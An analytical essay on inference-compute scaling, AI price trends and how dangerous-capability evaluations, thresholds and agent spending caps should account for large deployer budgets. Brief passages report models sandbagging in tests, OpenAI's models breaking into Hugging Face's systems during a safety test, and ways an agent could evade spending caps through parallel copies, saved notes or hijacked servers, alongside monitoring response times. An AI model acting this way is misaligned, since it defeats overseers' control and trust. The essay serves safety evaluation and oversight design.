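Forecasts of voting accuracy have the same problem. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows how to use two answers per question to calculate upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of a larger vote, including a vote with unlimited samples. Different curves can fit between those bounds, so a single forecast needs extra assumptions.

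Voting accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies this on tests with two possible answers, where it can happen if the questions differ in difficulty. For example, accuracy can rise and then fall if a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes per question | Accuracy |
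|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 50% |

The first few votes help because they quickly correct occasional mistakes on the easy questions, while the harm on the hard questions builds up more slowly. A tester who stopped at five votes would probably wrongly predict further gains.

### Checking a forecast against a larger budget

The most direct test of a forecasting method is to hide the results from the largest budget, predict them from the smaller ones and compare the predictions with the actual results. Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath allow such a test. Coverage was 29% with one run and 43% with eight. Each forecast below passes through both figures.

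| Method | Forecast for 32 runs |
|---|---|
| Straight line against the logarithm of runs | 52% |
| Logistic curve | 53% |
| Beta distribution of success rates | 50% |
| Measured coverage | 46% |

All three forecasts are 4 to 7 points too high, even though they extrapolate only fourfold. A beta curve can represent many problems with success rates near zero, but not a separate group with rates of exactly zero. FrontierMath probably had such a group, since some of its answer keys were wrong. Including the intermediate runs would probably have lowered the forecasts, because the gains were already shrinking.

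The error on the hidden budget is a rough guide to the uncertainty of the next forecast, though probably an underestimate if the next step is longer. It is also of little use for predicting results with a different harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra's apparent plateau in the sixties on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared with the Provider Adapter.

For long-running agents, even this check takes a lot of compute, because the hidden result has to come from a full-length run. AISI still lists as an open question whether runs with smaller budgets can predict performance at high budgets, and is developing methods for making such predictions.

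## How much inference compute a deployer can buy

Evaluators rarely make very long runs, mainly because they have to pay for so many runs. AISI's main experiment covered 398 tasks, six models and two feedback conditions, with five runs of each combination:

398 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 23,880 runs

A deployer may care about only one problem, such as a flaw in a widely used program or an unproved conjecture. The table shows what $1 million buys in each case at GPT-6 Astra's output price, excluding input costs.

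| Use of $1 million | Runs | Money per run | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment of AISI's size | 23,880 | $42 | 840,000 |
| One model, 100 problems, five runs each | 500 | $2,000 | 40 million |
| One problem | 1 | $1 million | 20 billion |

The difference can determine whether a model seems able to do a task. If a $42 attempt solves a problem once in 5,000 tries, an evaluator who makes five attempts has a 99.9% chance of seeing only failures. A deployer who spends the whole $1 million on attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, though finding it among 23,880 answers requires a reliable verifier. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an even larger ratio. Someone who cares about only a few important tasks could use 100,000 times the usual inference compute on them, and might get results that otherwise require a new tier of model.

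In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen despite falling token prices, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars, a heavy expense for a small academic group.

Evaluators sometimes spend more per task than deployers do. A company that answers millions of routine questions spends far less on each than ARC Prize spent on a single game. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, runs each model until its performance seems to have levelled off. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, METR sometimes spends many times the amount needed to reach that point.

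### Units for a budget

Consider a run at GPT-6 Astra's prices with eight samples, each with 5,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Assume the model generates 100 tokens a second and a person would charge $120 for the same task.

| Unit | Size of the budget | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 840,000 | Treats tokens from large and small models as equal |
| Money | $40.40 | Changes with prices, even if the computation stays the same |
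| Elapsed time | 17 minutes in parallel, 2.2 hours in sequence | Ignores how many copies run at once |
| Share of human cost | 34% | Depends on whose wage is the comparison |

Token counts also include cached tokens, the repeated input that providers discount, so two runs with equal counts can have quite different bills. Gundlach and colleagues found that cached tokens make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified but hardly matter on GPQA Diamond.

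Dollar prices can also mislead. A common way to calculate a single price for a model is to assume three input tokens for every output token, which gives $20 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. The run in the table produces 20 output tokens for every input token, so it costs $48 per million. Prices also include the provider's profit, and for an unreleased model they may be guesses, as the two restatements of o3's cost showed.

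Elapsed time matters to a user waiting for an answer, but it is a poor measure of compute when samples run in parallel, as many of o3's did.

Share of human cost shows whether using the model makes economic sense. But it can't be calculated for a task with no human price, such as proving an unsolved conjecture. It can also make a model that often fails look cheaper than it is. If the run in the table succeeds half the time and a failed attempt is worthless, each success costs about $81 on average, or two-thirds of what the person charges.

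### Larger tasks and larger shares of human cost

Spending on inference can rise for longer if models are taking on larger tasks than if they are spending more on the same task. Suppose one model completes a task that takes a person one hour for $6, and its successor completes an eight-hour task for $48. A person paid $120 an hour would charge $120 for the first task and $960 for the second, so both models cost 5% of the human price. This kind of improvement can continue without making AI less competitive with people. If the successor instead cost $480, its share would be 50% of the human price, and one more doubling of that share would eliminate its price advantage.

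On this argument, only the second case is the kind of inference scaling that should raise concerns about cost. A single model can show both patterns. Its cost grows roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further hour of work takes more compute than the last. A better model may extend the proportional range, so it can do longer tasks at the same share of human cost.

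Toby Ord is concerned that the share is rising too. In December 2025, he used a METR chart of performance against cost to estimate the "hourly" cost of several agents, which is the cost of a task that the model completes half the time, divided by the hours a person would need for it. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what a model could do.

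| Model | Length of task for a person | Cost per human hour | Cost of the task | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | 100% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 292% |

For GPT-5, the longer task cost about 25 times as much as the shorter one. The increase divides into the two parts:

25 ≈ 2.7 (longer task) × 9.2 (larger share of human cost)

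Most of the increase was therefore of a kind that cannot continue for long. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend shows when models can first do a task, which is some time before using them for it is affordable.

The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Ord acknowledged. The chart covers few models, and Ord compared their costs with their abilities rather than their release dates, so the comparison does not directly show a trend over time. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's price, and Ord suspected that these estimates were several times too high. Dividing them all by three would put GPT-5 at $40 an hour on two-hour tasks, well below the human price. The ninefold rise in cost between the two task lengths would remain,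 since both costs would fall by the same factor.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. The essay also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even the initial cost should be compared with what people would charge for the same work.

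Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the record score on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching a given score fell. Both can happen at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times more. Ord's concern therefore applies to a deployer who needs the best available performance now, while Epoch AI's reply applies to one who can wait. Neither argument settles whether AI's cost at the frontier is rising over time relative to human cost, because that requires cost data for many more models, arranged by release date.

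### How fast the price of a fixed performance falls

Epoch AI's estimate, the best known, is that the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI chose a score, such as GPT-4's result on GPQA Diamond, and listed each new model that matched or beat it at a lower price per token than any earlier model that had done so. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date to get the yearly rate, and repeated this for several scores on six benchmarks.

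The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024. The fall is about 27-fold a year when calculated from those two prices alone, and 40-fold from the fitted line. The fastest trend, for matching GPT-4o on the same test, is based on only four models released over seven months. Their prices fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the figure of about 900-fold a year assumes that pace lasted a full year.

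This method leaves out reasoning models because they generate so many more tokens that a price per token would be misleading. Ruiloba Portilla avoided the problem by estimating the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That cost fell by a median of 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-fitting trends was 32,000-fold, mostly because the trend for one score level started with o1, an extremely expensive model. Excluding that level reduced the weighted average to 27-fold, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

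Gundlach and colleagues also used the cost of a full benchmark run, but fitted one regression to each benchmark:

log(cost) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c gives the change in cost over time at an equal score. The main results cover models from April 2024 to November 2025 that were either cheaper or better than those before them. Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of AIME-style questions (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall.

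Two other studies, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), used posted token prices and found much slower declines.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | 9 to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cheapest model at a given score, per run of the index | 73-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Efficient models at a given score, per benchmark run | 5 to 10-fold |
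| Du | Posted token prices of economy and mid-tier models | 1.6 to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Posted token prices, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the current fall at 13-fold a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies track different prices. Suppose a model that scores 60% costs $10, and a year later a rival with the same score launches at $1 while the old model stays at $10. The lowest price for a 60% score has fallen tenfold, the average price has fallen only 1.8-fold, to $5.50, and the old model's price has not changed. A deployer who can switch models benefits from the tenfold fall, so the studies of the cheapest or most efficient models are the most relevant here.

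Rising token use accounts for another part. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it writes five times as many, each answer costs half as much. Zhu's data did not show that the cost per completed task fell after adjusting for quality.

How fast costs fall also depends on the required score. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Prices for a newly reached level of performance probably start high because only one or two companies can offer it.

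Benchmark scores may exaggerate progress as well. A small model trained on material like the test can match a larger model's score without matching its ability elsewhere, and its low price then counts as a fall in the price of that ability. The 2026 Epoch AI essay describes its own earlier estimate as unusually vulnerable to this problem and gives a rough figure of 5- to 10-fold a year instead. When Zhu removed six possibly contaminated reference points from the capability scale, the estimated yearly fall shrank by between 0.40 and 0.51 log units under two of the methods for handling measurement error, compared with a main estimate of 0.51.

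American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Part of this drop came from buying less capable models, because the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

For a deployer choosing the cheapest adequate model, the best-supported estimate is that the price of a given task falls 5 to 10-fold a year. The newer 13-fold figure is not far above that range. If prices fall 5 to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

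### What cheaper tokens buy from the same model

When the price of one model's tokens falls, the same money buys more of them, and the deployer moves along the model's curve of score against tokens. The gain depends on the slope:

extra points = points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(old price ÷ new price)

For the same spending, a tenfold price cut would add about 5.3 points on the o3 preview's curve. Where scores have plateaued, the cut would only lower the cost of reaching the existing score.

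The estimates of 5 to 10-fold a year do not describe this movement, because most of that fall comes from new models. Zhu found that the posted price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year, which at o3's slope is worth

5.3 × log₁₀(1.07) ≈ 0.16 points.

The tenfold fall reflects savings that came from newer models, so applying it to an old model would overstate how much cheaper that model gets. Adding it to a forecast that already uses a new model's better curve would count the same progress twice.

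Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a partial exception because many companies compete to host them. According to Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2-7B fell from 20 cents to 13 cents per million tokens in under five months, so the same budget could buy about one and a half times as many samples from the same model. With a commercial model whose price is stable, a deployer gets more inference compute mostly by spending more.

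### Limits on buying more

A commercial provider can limit a customer's spending. GPT-6 Astra writes at most 128,000 tokens per response, so the 20 billion tokens that $1 million buys would take at least 156,250 responses. Providers also commonly limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. At 2 million tokens per minute, 20 billion tokens would take about a week. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, and a provider that suspects misuse can close the account.

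Delay limits serial work more strictly than cost does, because spending more can reduce it only a little. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of 20 billion tokens would take more than six years. A thousand copies running in parallel could generate as many tokens in a little over two days, but this helps only if the problem can be divided or a verifier can choose among their attempts.

Hardware mainly limits how many tasks can have a large budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a $1 million task would be about 0.01% of its bill for that quarter. But if every task got a hundred times more compute, Ord points out, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so the average budget could have grown by the same factor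 if the number of tasks had stayed the same. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and demand for them still exceeds supply.

When someone runs an open-weight model or a stolen commercial model on their own hardware, the developer cannot cap their spending, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Ord argues that inference scaling makes such models less attractive for large-scale use, since the user still has to pay for all the computation. But that cost may be small for someone who wants only a few results, such as information needed for a biological weapon, and extra compute could make more models capable of producing them.

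How much extra inference compute helps depends on the model. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. The study also compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, at three effort settings. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Ord notes that gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and that getting past that point takes substantial research and engineering. A deployer with $1 million for one task may therefore stop benefiting from more compute long before spending it all.

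## Using cost-performance curves in capability assessments

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model's ability passes a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. Finding a capability is informative at any budget, because anyone who can spend as much can probably get the same result. If a test doesn't find the capability, it shows only that the model failed with the compute and harness it had. A deployer may spend thousands of times more on one task than the tester did, so a finding that a model is below a threshold holds only up to some budget.

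### Thresholds without a budget

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued in June 2026 that a safety threshold means little without a stated inference budget. He cited Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google released without its own model card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). In an extreme case, Deep Think used over 1,400 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro at its usual budget would reveal little about a product that can reason at such length. One card could cover both products if testers had given Gemini 3 Pro as much compute as Deep Think uses, but readers would know this only if the card included the budget.

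In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown made a similar case against single-number benchmarks. Brown argued that a single score hides trends that matter for safety, because longer reasoning, harnesses and groups of cooperating models all raise performance as inference compute grows. Brown proposed that evaluators measure performance as a curve against compute. Benchmark designers would update their tests to allow for realistic high-compute use, and companies would similarly update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that link test results to safeguards.

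The budget has to be realistic because an unlimited one would make thresholds useless. With endless samples and a perfect verifier, any model with a nonzero chance of solving each task would eventually solve them all and cross every threshold.

### What developers' policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

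OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound and reassesses its tests as elicitation techniques improve.

These rules are demanding, but the passage on elicitation doesn't include a number of tokens, dollars or samples. The highest setting determines how long a model reasons in one attempt, but not how many attempts it makes. The o3 preview's two runs on the semi-private puzzles differed in the number of attempts.

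The framework also requires a new assessment when a significant change in deployment means the old one no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding significant new features. A high-compute mode such as Deep Think could well count as a new feature. A price cut, or a customer's decision to spend a hundred times more on an existing product, probably would not, although either could have the same effect.

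Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI does consider cost. It tracks a danger only if the same actor could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. Applying this reasoning to tests would mean measuring what a model can do for a particular actor at a particular cost.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. The amount of compute used in testing matters most for the self-improvement finding, because more compute could show that a model reaches High. In the other two areas, more compute would change the category only if it raised a model to Critical.

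OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Knowing the cost per flaw would help defenders estimate how many groups could afford to use such a model if they gained access to it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company's risk reports should contain and provides for outside reviewers, who could ask what budget was used to reach a finding of low risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds. The Act's threshold counts the compute used in training, so the amount of inference compute users buy doesn't affect whether a model meets it.

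Some developers have published results showing how inference compute affects performance. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model as evidence that more inference compute improves performance in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that it also does so in other interactive tasks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate, and it may include such results in the revision.

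### What a test report should contain

AISI recommends reporting a cost-performance curve, especially when performance may still be rising at the largest budget tested. In that case, the highest score is a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports both reach and reliability at each.

Reporting how many tasks a model can solve with a larger budget helps show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that allowed too little compute. Suppose two models each score 20% at $10 per task. At $100, the first still solves only the same tasks, while the second solves 45%. A report with only the $10 scores would make the models look equally capable.

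McFadyen and colleagues add that a report should describe the test's rules and justify them by the deployment the test represents. These rules include how often the model may submit an answer, whether it is told if an answer is correct, and whether it uses its compute in one long run or several short ones. Telling a model whether its answer is right is most reasonable when the deployer could find out too.

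The low end of the curve also matters because it shows what people with little money could do. A model that reaches 50% for $5 is affordable for far more potential attackers than one that needs $5,000 to do so, even if both reach 60% at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models with the same protocol and the same wide range of budgets.

AISI is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the amount of compute a test needs before a low score is meaningful. Its approach is to check whether a model's reach has stopped rising as compute increases, but an evaluator has to use more compute than that budget to confirm that reach has levelled off.

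A minimum token budget set for one generation of models can also be too low for the next. AISI found that many earlier models levelled off quickly in security tests because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from failures. Since November 2025, newer models have made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. The minimum depends on the task too, since a budget large enough for a task that takes a person an hour will probably be too small for one that takes a week.

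### Whose budget counts

The relevant deployer depends on the danger. OpenAI's thresholds have no budgets attached, but their definitions suggest whose spending an evaluator should consider.

| Threshold | Relevant deployer | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological: helps a novice create a known threat | One person or a small group | Limited money and little skill with harnesses |
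| Critical, biological: helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat | A well-funded laboratory or a state | Very high spending on one project |
| High, cyber: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | A criminal group | Each attack has to cost less than it earns |
| Critical, cyber: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | A state or a major criminal group | A few successes can justify a large budget |
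| High, self-improvement: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant | OpenAI itself | The cost multiplies by the number of researchers |

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026), Tommaso Cerruti argues that evaluators should consider how much attackers would find it worthwhile to spend. An attacker can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and spend more on the approaches that seem promising. This can get past a model's refusals and make better use of its abilities once it cooperates. Cerruti considers fixed safety checks useful but insufficient, and proposes that every safety claim come with the conditions under which it holds.

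A simple calculation shows how an attacker's best budget depends on the reward. Let V be the value of a successful attack, B the budget and p(B) the chance of success:

expected profit = V × p(B) − B

Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks at $10 per task and gains 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget. If the attacker cannot tell in advance how hard a task is, the score is a reasonable estimate of p(B). One more dollar raises the chance of success by 0.08 ÷ (B × ln 10), so spending more pays off as long as V times this amount is greater than 1. Profit is highest when

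B = 0.08 × V ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.035 × V.

| Value of success | Most profitable budget | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $174 | 40% |
| $50,000 | $1,740 | 48% |
| $1 million | $34,700 | 58% |

If the safety threshold is 50%, this model is below it for attacks worth $50,000 and above it for attacks worth $1 million. An attacker with stolen access might not pay for compute, and a politically motivated one might ignore profit. For these attackers, the available money or compute is a better guide than the expected return.

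Testing at high budgets matters more when a single success could do enormous harm. An attack that shuts down a power grid does not have to be cheap or repeatable, and a state could easily afford a million dollars of compute to carry it out. For crimes that depend on volume, such expensive capabilities often hardly matter in practice. Criminals will not spend $2,000 on compute for a fraud that earns $500, and a model that needs $2,000 of compute for a job adds little if a human specialist would do it for $1,000. An assessment should therefore report the cost and relate it to the kind of harm, so that decision-makers can see who could afford it.

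### A worked assessment

A developer might want to sell access to the model in the last example, but require extra safeguards if the model can complete at least 50% of the hacking tasks. The developer expects its most determined customers to spend up to $1,000 per task, so the evaluator needs to determine whether the model could reach 50% within that budget.

#### Choosing the protocol

The test should give the model the resources such a customer would have. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so the evaluator allows repeated attempts and tells the model whether each one succeeded. The evaluator also uses the best harness a customer could obtain, including one that keeps the model's notes or reasoning between calls. For a task without a clear sign of success, such as drafting a plan, it would be better to score only the model's final answer.

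The choice of harness also affects how much testing the evaluator can afford. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent setups. Evaluators can use a few cheap trials to rule out wasteful setups before starting the expensive runs.

#### Measuring several budgets

The evaluator runs 100 tasks and records how much had been spent when each success occurred, so one set of runs to $100 also gives the results for smaller budgets. The model scores 22% at $1, 30% at $10 and 38% at $100. Its score is still rising by 8 points for each tenfold increase in spending, and AISI counts a curve as level only when that gain is below 1 point. The 38% is therefore a lower bound on what the customer could achieve with $1,000.

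Each full set of runs costs at most $10,000 at this budget. Five sets at $1,000 per task would cost up to $500,000, which supports the objection that high-budget tests are too expensive. By comparison, Hugging Face describes an academic project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. AISI mentions a much more expensive test, a software-rebuilding benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a billion tokens would cost at least $10,000 before any discount for repeated input.

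Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on safety testers, and that some now get far less time with a model before its release. More testing can also be dangerous. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The evaluator can save money by using the largest budget only where it might change the result. The model has already solved 38 tasks, so only the other 62 could raise its score. Running 20 of these, chosen at random, at $1,000 each would cost $20,000. If the forecast gain of 8 points is right, the model should solve about 8 of the 62 unsolved tasks, or two or three of the 20. The chance that it solves none would be

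(1 − 8/62)^20 ≈ 6%.

Zero successes would be fairly good evidence that the gains had slowed. Ten successes would suggest a total score near 70%, well above the threshold. This smaller test could detect a plateau or a sudden jump for a fraction of the full cost, but it could not distinguish a score of 46% from one of 50%.

#### Extrapolating with a range

Before paying for those runs, the evaluator can extrapolate the measured curve by one tenfold step. The measured gain of 8 points per step is uncertain, so it makes sense to try a range of gains.

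| Gain per tenfold increase | Predicted score at $1,000 | Budget needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 43% | $25,100 |
| 8 points | 46% | $3,160 |
| 11 points | 49% | $1,230 |

The curve rises slowly, so a 6-point difference in the predicted score corresponds to a 20-fold difference in the budget needed to reach the threshold.

Testing only 100 tasks adds uncertainty. If these are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the 95% interval around 38% is about 10 points in each direction. Even if the gain is exactly 8 points, the score at $1,000 could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. The curve might also flatten just beyond the tested range, which straight-line forecasts don't account for.

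#### Comparing the result with the threshold

The best estimate is below the 50% threshold, but the range extends above it, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. A more accurate report would read: "With this harness and feedback on each attempt, the model completed 38% of 100 tasks at up to $100 each and was still improving. Its estimated score at $1,000 is 46%, with a plausible range of 36% to 56%."

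The developer's response should depend on how serious a mistake would be. OpenAI's framework recommends caution with a related problem, models that deliberately underperform in tests. If its testers cannot overcome this behaviour, they can use a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. The same approach here would mean treating the score as 56% and adding safeguards.

Projections can be too high, as straight-line projections were for GPT-5's repeated runs on FrontierMath, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary safeguards that delay useful products. To reduce this risk, developers could respond to a projected threshold crossing with more testing and preparation, and wait for stronger evidence before imposing the strictest limits. In OpenAI's framework, a high score on an automated test can lead to a deeper investigation, and work on safeguards can start once a model appears likely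 to cross a threshold.

Astra is an example of this approach and its drawbacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities and immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Before confirming the finding on 1 September, it reported that a significant number of research workloads were still paused until they met its stricter security standard. If the first assessment had been a false alarm, OpenAI would have lost several weeks of work on those projects. A missed warning could have left a dangerous model under weaker protection for the same period.

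#### Deciding when to test again

An assessment becomes outdated as the same money buys more performance. Suppose the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, the upper end of the best-supported range for new models. After one year, the customer's $1,000 would buy performance that cost $10,000 at the time of the assessment.

| Time from the test | Equivalent budget at today's prices | Predicted score |
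|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | 46% |
| 6 months | $3,160 | 50% |
| 1 year | $10,000 | 54% |
| 2 years | $100,000 | 62% |

The predicted score reaches the threshold after six months, or almost nine months if prices fall only fivefold a year. Most of this fall in prices comes from new models. If the price of this model falls by only 7% a year, it will take about 16 years before $1,000 buys the required compute. The six-month date is therefore an estimate of when someone could buy this level of performance from any company, and it is most useful for planning defences. For this model, a sudden price cut, a new harness or a higher spending limit is a better reason to test again than time passing.

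Updating a model can also change which tasks it can complete, so a developer cannot assume that the old version's successes and failures will carry over. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

### Whether the scores carry over to dangerous work

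It would be a mistake to apply the slope of a curve from ARC-AGI or AIME to hacking or biological weapons, because on those tests a model can make a thousand attempts at a short question without changing anything in the outside world.

Cybersecurity has some of the same features, because software can often confirm that an attack has worked. AISI has also measured rising curves on security tasks directly, so evaluators there don't need to rely on mathematics scores. But its tests allow repeated failures, which a real target might notice. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the target detects and blocks the attacker after 20% of failures. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

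0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%,

however much the attacker can spend. Without detection, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same software would do much better than 21%, so the right estimate depends on the target.

The difference is greater in biology. OpenAI tests how much a model can help across five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. Using more tokens might improve a plan, but it cannot make cells grow faster or establish whether an experiment will work. The framework therefore allows for laboratory studies and expert investigation as well as automated tests. A steep curve on written questions does not imply an equally steep one for laboratory work.

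Mathematics and puzzle scores can still help evaluators check a test. If a model makes good use of extra compute on difficult mathematics but gains nothing on a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the harness may be holding it back, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Trying a second harness on a few tasks is a cheap way to find out before reporting a plateau.

### Budget limits for autonomous agents

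The same reasoning applies when a company decides how much an AI agent may do without human approval. If testers have measured the agent's abilities only up to $100 per task, their results do not show what it could do with $1,000. The company can cap the agent's spending at $100 per task or test it at the higher budget before raising the limit.

A cap in tokens is safer than a cap in dollars. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, $100 buys 2 million tokens. If the price fell to a tenth of that, the same $100 cap would allow 20 million tokens, ten times as many as the testers had examined.

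The cap also has to cover all the work towards the same goal. An agent with a limit of $100 per attempt could spend $1,000 by making ten attempts or by giving parts of the task to nine copies of itself. If it saves notes between attempts, the attempts can amount to one long run. A limit on the total for each user or project makes the cap harder to evade, though a determined user could still divide a project among several accounts.

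Evaluators should retest a model when its harness changes, even if the token limit stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and at a lower cost, so a spending cap based on Standard harness tests would not have prevented the improvement.

Companies already have procedures that could include these limits. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. A deployer could require a similar review before increasing an agent's budget tenfold.

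OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitors, so raising a task's budget from $100 to $1,000 would raise the cost of monitoring from about $20 to about $200.

Monitoring speed also affects how much an agent can do before staff stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, an agent generating 100 tokens a second could write 360,000 tokens, worth $18, before being stopped, and a thousand copies could write 360 million. An agent's permissions should therefore limit both its spending and how many copies can run at once.

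An agent with a spending cap still needs controls on what it can access. Deleting a company's files takes very few tokens, so an agent can do serious damage without reaching the cap. An agent with internet access might also get around the cap by using another company's model or a server it has broken into. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone and began monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. A spending cap needs similar protection, and the system that enforces it must be outside the agent's control.

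A developer cannot enforce such limits after releasing a model's weights. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do before such a release, because outsiders will be able to do it afterwards. For the same reason, testers should use the largest budgets that outsiders might use, and allow for computing becoming cheaper.
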